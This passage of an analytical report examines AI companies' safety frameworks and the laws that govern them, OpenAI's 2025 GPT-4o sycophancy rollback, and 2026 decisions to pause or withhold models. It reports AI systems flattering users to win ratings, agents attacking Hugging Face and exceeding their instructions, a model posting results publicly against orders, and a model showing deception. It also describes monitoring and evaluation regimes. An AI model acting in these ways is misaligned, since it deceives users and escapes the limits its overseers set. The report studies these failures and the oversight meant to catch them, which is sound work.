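Two laws have made these documents more than voluntary statements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework and, within 30 days of a material change, the new version and a justification. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

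Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria and reassess it at least once a year. They must also send the office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

Neither law requires a company to list every commitment it altered. Zhu proposes requiring this, because a company can truthfully explain why it made its rules "less prescriptive" without telling readers which rules changed. The California law has not visibly helped so far. The strict rate was 60% across three revisions completed before it took effect and 67% across five afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect.

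The fines also give companies a reason to promise less. A developer that misses a weekly test it promised may have broken the law, but it probably wouldn't have if it had promised only to test "as appropriate." The EU limits this somewhat by setting criteria, so a framework can't be empty.

A company can manage the legal risk by covering its legal duties in a separate document. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework for its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026) and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has had a similar compliance document since December 2025. Zhu found that its changelog described four versions, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three, so nobody could check the changelog against them.

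OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is stricter than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. It covers much smaller harms, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If the residual risk is unacceptable, OpenAI will not release the model without further mitigations. OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates to the framework. The company presents material updates to the board's safety committee and publishes them, with reasons, within 30 days.

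In the new document, OpenAI also brings back part of what it dropped in 2025. "Harmful manipulation", which includes election interference and campaigns to influence public opinion, is one of the document's four risk categories. The other three each have three tiers of increasing danger, but manipulation has none. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Legal duties may thus have led OpenAI to restore the category without restoring a threshold that could delay a launch.

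The split makes it unclear which promises regulators can enforce. OpenAI names the new document as its framework under the California law, so the law may not cover promises found only in the Preparedness Framework. But the new document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on launches, which could give a regulator grounds to consider both.

### Learning or retreat

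Companies wrote their first frameworks before anyone had experience with them, so some of the promises were bound to be mistaken. If the early versions were too rigid, corrections would mostly loosen them, so Zhu's 75% figure isn't by itself evidence of bad faith. Some revisions also go the other way. When Google DeepMind updated its framework from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, it strengthened ten commitments and weakened six.

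The kinds of promises that companies gave up suggest retreat more than learning. Anthropic's duty to pause, Meta's ban on releasing high-risk models and Google DeepMind's threshold of twofold acceleration could each have forced an expensive decision on a particular date. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to restructure its policy before its models reached the higher danger levels. That is sensible planning if the old rules were unworkable, but it also means that the company relaxed them before they could constrain it. The case that companies were learning would be stronger if they published the test or incident that showed an old rule to be wrong.

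OpenAI came closer to this in August 2026, after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring of training and testing that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company also tightened the isolation of its research systems and promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, which it said no longer went far enough. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation before certain frontier training runs continue. These measures require substantial resources and respond to a known failure, and OpenAI adopted some of them before they appeared in its framework.

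Practice can thus be stricter than the text, but it can also be hard to reconcile with it. For a model with Critical cyber abilities, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The update had not yet appeared when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out such abilities in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while some work on Astra continued under tighter security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether the new security rules amounted to the safeguards it had to specify first, which the company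 itself judges.

Even the staffing behind a framework can be in dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denies this. The legal framework it published in May lists the Head of Preparedness among those who can propose changes, but that doesn't show how many people still do the work.

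## The failed launch review of the GPT-4o update in April 2025

Safety frameworks deal with catastrophes, but most AI company releases are routine updates that fall far below any capability threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI released such an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. In one, a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

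Some of OpenAI's own testers had sensed a problem before the launch. The company's post-mortem of 2 May explains why it went ahead anyway.

### What the review checked

OpenAI lists four kinds of check for a new version of the model and describes only the safety evaluations as blocking.

| Check | What it covered | Could it block a launch? | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Not described as blocking | Generally good |
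| Spot checks by expert testers | How the model feels to talk to | Not described as blocking | "Slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus replies about suicide and health | Yes, but tests of hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress | No failure reported |
| A/B test | User ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Not described as blocking | Good |

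OpenAI used its launch-blocking tests mainly to find ways a malicious user could do damage. A sycophantic model harms users who have no bad intent and may enjoy the conversation. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, although avoiding it was part of the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave.

OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work had not become part of the deployment process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one such project, which OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in autumn 2024. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The finding doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful, because lonely people may use a chatbot more,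 but it was a reason to be wary of treating more frequent use as a sign of a better model.

The company then had to choose between the testers' impressions and the quantitative results. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison considers letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers the biggest mistake of the episode. Lambert (2025) is more sympathetic in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements, nearly all of them favourable, and notes that researchers build their careers on improving measurable results.

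Georgetown Law also mentions a Financial Times report, published two weeks before the launch, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. The existing evaluations would not have exposed the problem even with more time, because none of them tracked sycophancy, but more time might have helped the expert testers work out what was bothering them.

### How user ratings taught the model to flatter

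OpenAI shapes a chat model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and developers choose how to weight them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of replies that agree with them.

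An example with invented numbers shows how the new signal could encourage flattery without any change to the old ones. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, training favours the honest reply only when

0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* > 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

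This holds only if *w* is below one third. Above that, training rewards flattery more than honesty, even though the primary signal still gives honesty the higher score. OpenAI has not published its actual weights. It initially assessed that the update's changes had together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings, and that the chatbot could get high scores from this model too easily.

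The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's engineers often test such changes separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. Separate tests can miss a problem that appears only when changes are combined, or one that grows a little with each change.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this failure because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the model had just been trained to earn. A model trained to win approval should do well in such a test whether or not it deserves to. The good result was therefore much weaker evidence than it would have been for a model trained without those ratings.

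The reward signal may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, as writing that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The post-mortem mentions the system prompt only as part of the fix.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the next two days, staff monitored early use while users posted examples of the model's absurd praise. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began rolling back the update on Monday 28 April, taking about 24 hours to avoid causing new faults.

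That week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller post-mortem followed on 2 May. OpenAI had noticed and reversed its mistake quickly, largely because the flattery was so blatant that people made fun of it. Subtler flattery could have lasted much longer.

### What employees told The New York Times

In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries published their own reconstruction, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported, as the post-mortem had, that the metrics outweighed the testers' unease and that training had given too much weight to replies users liked.

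The reporters add that engineers had built many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of the winning version, which became known as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had mentioned only "usage patterns". Lambert, by contrast, had heard from leading people who train chatbots' behaviour at AI companies that they didn't consider user retention at all. Both accounts can be true, since product staff may choose a version for its retention figures even if the people who trained it never aimed to improve them.

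The two accounts also give the checks in a different order. The post-mortem lists the A/B test last, but the newspaper reported that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, raised its concerns after HH had come out ahead in the A/B tests. If so, the team was objecting to a version that already had strong test results.

The accounts differ most on whether anyone had named the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But according to three employees, the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The team may have used the word on Slack and written something vaguer in its formal feedback, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had discussed the risk for some time. The difference matters because a warning that the model flatters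 people is much harder to dismiss than a comment that it is "slightly off".

OpenAI also had warnings from outside the review. In March, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators searched conversations for problems like fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of psychological distress.

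The newspaper also casts doubt on how much the rollback fixed. OpenAI had told users that they were back on a version with "more balanced responses". That version, called GG internally, dated from late March, and Altman had written that the "last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. The company later confirmed that it had also adjusted GG's system prompt, which suggests that it wasn't fully satisfied with that version either.

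HH was online for only about four days, so it can't explain crises that developed over weeks or months of conversation. If GG contributed to them, its launch in March may have done the most harm, but the post-mortem doesn't cover that launch. GG may also have made HH harder to judge, because testers who compared HH with a model that already flattered users would have seen a smaller change than if they had compared it with an older one. This resembles the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA, although nobody has shown that it happened here.

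### What became of the promised changes

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. When Georgetown Law reviewed the company's promises on 30 July 2025, it found only high-level summaries of the fixes and no independent verification. Eight days later, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report for its next major model, included a sycophancy test. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the replacement gave sycophantic replies 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

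These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If the same scoring method produced the published results, the model may have learned to give answers that score well as well as to flatter less, much as its predecessor had learned to give answers that users rated highly. Measuring real conversations reduces this problem only if the scoring method detects subtle flattery.

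OpenAI did not keep publishing the score for its main chat models. Neither the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) nor the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) includes a sycophancy result. The company may still run the test internally, but outsiders can't use these cards to check whether flattery has returned.

The research on emotional reliance took longer to become part of launch review. GPT-5 launched in August 2025 without a test for emotional reliance. OpenAI later built one and ran it on August's default model, using conversations chosen to be difficult, and 51% of the replies complied with OpenAI's policies. In late October, nearly six months after the post-mortem, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future releases.

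However, OpenAI did not strictly require models to pass that test before launch. In November, both GPT-5.1 models did worse on it than the models they replaced, and OpenAI released them while it investigated. This may have been reasonable, since the drop was slight, one of the two models did better in real conversations, and the faster model still did better than August's version. But OpenAI has not published a pass mark, so nobody outside the company can tell how large a drop would have stopped the launch. Willison complained that OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about what the tests contained.

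OpenAI had also promised to block launches over behaviour problems "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Two later releases seem to conflict with the spirit of this promise. In March 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on self-harm evaluations, but OpenAI released it after trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-5.6 Sol in August. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the share of the model's messages that broke the self-harm policy in simulated conversations rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase. Trials with real users again showed no increase, and OpenAI launched the model with a promise to keep monitoring it.

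Such A/B tests can easily miss a change in rare conversations, as OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.1 card. OpenAI estimates that one message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thinking, so a trial with 100,000 messages would include only about 50 of them. If the share of bad replies to those messages doubled from 4% to 8%, there would be four bad replies instead of two, which could easily be chance. OpenAI has not published the size of its trials. It runs the simulated conversations without the extra safeguards that protect ChatGPT users, and it chooses difficult cases, so the results may exaggerate the danger, but the A/B test didn't rule it out.

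Blocking tests have become more common for risks from AI agents acting on their own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new blocking alignment evaluations that the model had to go through before staff could widely use it as a coding agent. Later in 2026, OpenAI shelved a planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in alignment tests. These cases show that OpenAI will hold back a model because of its behaviour, but not that it would hold back a popular chatbot for flattering people.

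The opt-in alpha phase, in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it before launch, was a weaker promise because OpenAI planned it only for "some cases". Neither the GPT-5.1 card nor the GPT-5.3 Instant card mentions an alpha phase, and both refer only to trials that measure replies in ordinary use. OpenAI may have run alpha tests without reporting them. It did keep a related promise from its first explanation, to let users choose among personalities for the chatbot. That gives users more control but doesn't help OpenAI find problems before a launch.

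The company has done best at telling users about updates. In the post-mortem, it regretted not announcing the April update proactively, although Altman had posted on launch day that the update "improved both intelligence and personality". It promised to announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations. OpenAI published safety results for the October 2025 update 24 days after the update came into use. In August 2026, however, OpenAI described its changes in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) and released the safety card, with its unfavourable self-harm result, on the same day. The card also included scores for two smaller updates from May and June.

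### Hindsight and vague objections

OpenAI's post-mortem is a selective source. The company had access to the training data and test results, and it admitted a mistake that its critics could not have documented. But it did not publish the testers' comments or the A/B results, or name the person who approved the launch. Its description of the reward signal is also an early assessment, not an experimental result. A stronger test would have been to retrain the model without the new signal and see whether the flattery disappeared.

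The testers' warning was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it hasn't said how often testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out fine. Lambert writes that models often feel odd, and that testers can struggle to tell what is wrong or whether anything is. He wonders whether the April version was a better assistant for most purposes and failed mainly in personal reflection and debate.

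A rule that blocked every launch a tester vaguely objected to could therefore stop many good ones. Suppose that a company prepares 20 updates, two of them harmful, and that testers object to 80% of the harmful ones and 30% of the rest. On average they would object to seven updates, only 1.6 of them harmful, so more than three quarters of the blocked launches would have been fine.

But an objection can trigger a short delay for further tests instead of a permanent block. If those tests reliably identified the harmful updates, seven delays would prevent 1.6 bad launches. The policy would be worthwhile if a bad launch did more than about four times the damage of a delay. When OpenAI released the April update, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and nothing in the post-mortem suggests that the update was urgent.

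OpenAI could also have built on existing sycophancy tests. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public datasets. Still, a quick test might have missed much of the problem. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of 390 multi-turn scenarios designed to elicit sycophancy, found that 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply. GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the scenarios.

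A launch gate that measured only sycophancy could approve a model that is cold to people who need support. *FIGS* also has 110 scenarios in which the user deserves validation. Instructing the models to prioritise accuracy reduced GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures to 3.1% but raised its failures in these scenarios from 0.9% to 15.5%. The other seven models also got worse at validation, and about half of the failures under this instruction were severe.

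## Launches that safety reviews delayed or stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a new model because its test results were bad. OpenAI held back a model or paused its own research over safety several times that year. In 2025, it had released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, because it gave good test results more weight than its testers' unease.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet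 the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond the user's request without checking back.

OpenAI had just reported progress on these qualities. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, rated that model better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a letter to Altman dated 9 September, however, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reports that OpenAI had made GPT-6 Astra harder to audit and more prone to deception. If those reports were right, GPT-6 Astra had already regressed, and GPT-6.1 did worse still.

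NPR attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers but does not name the person who made the decision. Under the company's safety framework, the chief executive or a delegate has the final say on launches, so Jain may have been announcing someone else's decision.

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collects comments from outside researchers. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision one small step and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the matter, since nobody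 would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is a little unfair, because there are agreed standards for car brakes but not for how much deception is acceptable in an AI agent. Baronchelli also noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to tell how likely the model was to cause harm.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This suggests that Astra met the standard GPT-6.1 had missed, but outsiders can't check how much it improved because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1.

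### What limited use can reveal

A few months earlier, OpenAI had paused its own staff's access to a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), some employees were using the model under monitoring when it took actions that nobody had approved, of kinds that the company's tests had not covered. In one case, it published results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only to the company's internal Slack.

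Staff turned these failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions. They also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed what happened. When they replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged the ones that got through to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards for several weeks. It had also begun adjusting them to interrupt users less, since the first version was deliberately cautious.

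OpenAI presents the episode as an argument for *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a system in steps, learning from how people use it and improving the safeguards before the next step. The company's reasoning is that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every failure, because test conditions never fully match real use. Limited, monitored use exposes some of the remaining failures while few people can be affected and the company can still withdraw the model. Those failures then become tests for later versions.

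Real use can reveal rare problems that testing misses. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one session out of 5,000. The chance of seeing this at least once is about 10% in 500 test sessions and about 98% in 20,000 sessions of ordinary use. A company that relied on testing alone would probably approve the model without knowing about the problem.

But those 20,000 sessions would also produce four real failures on average. That may be acceptable if each failure is small and the company can undo it, but not if one failure could be a catastrophe. The long-running model's unauthorised post was harmless, since it described a faster way to train a small language model, and OpenAI quickly took it down. But other people had already read it, and at least six later record-setting entries in a public contest credited it. If the post had contained confidential data, OpenAI would have taken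 it down too late to prevent a leak.

OpenAI's account appeared one day before the company disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The attack took place during testing, so a cautious release to a few users could not have revealed the danger first. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. If so, companies need to apply the logic of iterative deployment to training and testing as well, starting with weak models and limited tools and moving to stronger models and more tools only as the safeguards prove effective.

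The argument for iterative deployment can also support either speed or caution. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, agreed with most of an OpenAI post praising iterative deployment but accused the company of rewriting its history with GPT-2. OpenAI had released that language model in stages over most of 2019 because the company was worried about misuse. A staged release is a slow form of iterative deployment. Safety depends on how long a company waits at each stage and what result would make it stop.

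### The price of the August pause

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped the research runs that it considered riskiest and decided one by one which could resume. On 7 August, the possibility that Astra had Critical cyber abilities gave OpenAI a second reason to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told the White House it planned to delay the release.

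OpenAI said on 18 August that the two-week pause had applied to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and that staff were using smaller runs to check the safeguards before starting the largest one. Many other research jobs were waiting to meet stricter security rules, with safety research given priority. The company wrote that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune reported in August 2026 that the pause was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development in response to safety concerns.

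The new monitoring adds a lasting computing overhead of roughly 20%, so a company with a fixed amount of computing power can do only about 83% (1/1.2) as much of the monitored work as before. OpenAI has said it will not bill customers for the overhead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

OpenAI also shifted the burden of proof to the people who want to continue. If the monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. In the GPT-4o review, by contrast, testers with vague doubts would have had to show that something was wrong.

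Before July, OpenAI applied its monitoring mainly to the work it considered most dangerous. It accepted the much higher cost of broader monitoring only after the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that proposals for it would have been hard to get accepted earlier. The timing doesn't prove that the attack caused the change. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident, although it had underscored the urgency. Astra's abilities also gave OpenAI a separate reason to act. But a source told Axios that the incident had begun a broader shift in how AI companies thought about building larger models safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

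Anthropic, by contrast, said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet it had reported similar behaviour in its internal testing, and the UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Evidently, a company doesn't have to pause after an incident if its executives believe its existing safeguards are good enough.

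The pause was expensive, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only 27 days after announcing the delay. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes the company's president calling it a "generational leap". The August measures did not solve the problem. In the week before it withheld GPT-6.1, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing more cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. This time it set no date and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

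Computing power was also scarce by then. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A shortage makes it harder to spare computing power for monitoring, but it can make a training pause easier to accept, because the company may be able to use the idle chips to serve customers. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason.

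### Releasing a model to some users only

A company that won't release a model to everyone can still release it to some people. Anthropic did this in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available, with strong restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Fortune reported on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI also planned to give only a handful of partners access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

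Offering two versions of a model reduces the usual conflict between preventing misuse and avoiding over-refusal. A single filter strict enough to stop criminals will also refuse security engineers who need to find weaknesses in their own systems. The company can instead keep the strict filter for the public and give the engineers a model that helps them.

The protection depends on how well the company screens applicants and how many it admits. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of letting someone dangerous use its access. With 10 organisations, the chance of at least one such failure is about 1% per year. With 1,000, it is about 63%. A company under pressure to sell its best model more widely could therefore lose much of the protection just by approving more organisations.

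Governments sometimes want to influence who gets access to a new model. In June, the US administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

Restricting access works best against people who would misuse a model. It helps less with a model that exceeds its instructions, because even a trustworthy customer can't prevent behaviour that neither they nor the company asked for. That may be partly why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with limits on its cyber abilities but withheld GPT-6.1 altogether.

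### Safety cases before training continues

On the day it confirmed it was withholding GPT-6.1, OpenAI published guidelines for safety documentation before frontier training continues, which would put a gate much earlier in development. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety cases have a long history in other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested using them for decisions about a company's internal use of a model. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Its interim requirements may be considerably less rigorous than a safety case in aviation or nuclear power.

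*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews training runs. The team that wants to train the model writes a safety argument. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report that the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If a problem discovered later, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety argument, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that relied on that argument.

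Under OpenAI's guidelines, the senior leader in charge of a run is responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. Promotions in the interview studies depended on launches, whereas OpenAI's rule gives at least some people a personal reason to find problems early. It could also give them a reason to play down an incident, which makes the dissent report and independent access to records more important.

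The company's safety advisers can only make recommendations about a launch, so these individual vetoes are stronger. How much the vetoes add depends on whether the reviewers notice different flaws. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a given flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. But the reviewers all read a document by the same team, just as NASA's senior reviewers relied on data from the project groups, so they are likely to miss some of the same flaws. The dissent report helps by giving them a second account of the evidence.

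Reviewers also have to understand what they approve, and a busy executive may not follow a long technical argument. A company could check this by planting a known flaw in a practice safety case and seeing who finds it. It could also ask reviewers, before they sign, which piece of evidence would change their minds if it were wrong. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so there is no public record yet of a reviewer vetoing a run.

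### Outside assessors inside the companies

Companies have also begun to let outside organisations observe parts of this process. Anthropic committed to "embedded" evaluators with employee-like access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes making such evaluators part of future AI legislation.

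In October, Anthropic gave this kind of access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

OpenAI chose four organisations, which it presented in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November.

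| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards | Six weeks without pay, with a public report |
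| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in detail. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on every request for further access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions of confidential information. Transluce will say publicly which requests OpenAI declined and whether redactions affected its conclusions, and it will give the unredacted report to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

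The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The long-running model was one of these when it misbehaved, and so was Astra when OpenAI announced its delay. Transluce could report a similar problem to the board committee but not to the public.

Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

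Critics focused on the gap between this arrangement and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of the promise but is glad it exists, because nobody forced OpenAI to create it.

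The GPT-4o update shows why access to Slack matters. Employees described a Slack channel about sycophancy, but an assessor who could read only the formal test reports might have concluded that nobody had noticed the problem.

Transluce's published terms give it no power to stop a launch. It can take disagreements over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, and its findings may make it harder for executives to ignore a bad result. Ethics staff in the interview studies had this kind of influence too, but Transluce's assessors have the advantage that OpenAI doesn't decide their promotions.

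### When gates hold

The table compares the three decisions to stop with two releases that OpenAI approved.

| Decision | Evidence of a problem | Recent incident or outside pressure | What was available instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model: access paused | Unauthorised actions in internal use | The actions themselves; no known outside pressure | Older models for staff |
| Astra, August 2026: delayed | Possible Critical cyber abilities | Hugging Face attack | GPT-5.6 Sol |
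| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026: withheld | Bad results for deception and staying in scope | The same attack, newer incidents, political pressure | GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025: released | "Slightly off", according to testers | Little public pressure | The previous version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol update, August 2026: released | Three times as many self-harm policy breaches in simulations | Lawsuits over suicides | The previous version |

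In every case where OpenAI stopped, it had more definite evidence than a tester's unease. This fits Vaughan's prediction that reviewers act on clear threats and let ambiguous ones pass. But clear evidence was not enough to stop the GPT-5.6 Sol update. One difference is that OpenAI could also rely on a more favourable result from trials with real users. Another is that the self-harm failures endangered individual users, whereas an agent that exceeds its instructions can damage OpenAI's own systems or those of other companies.

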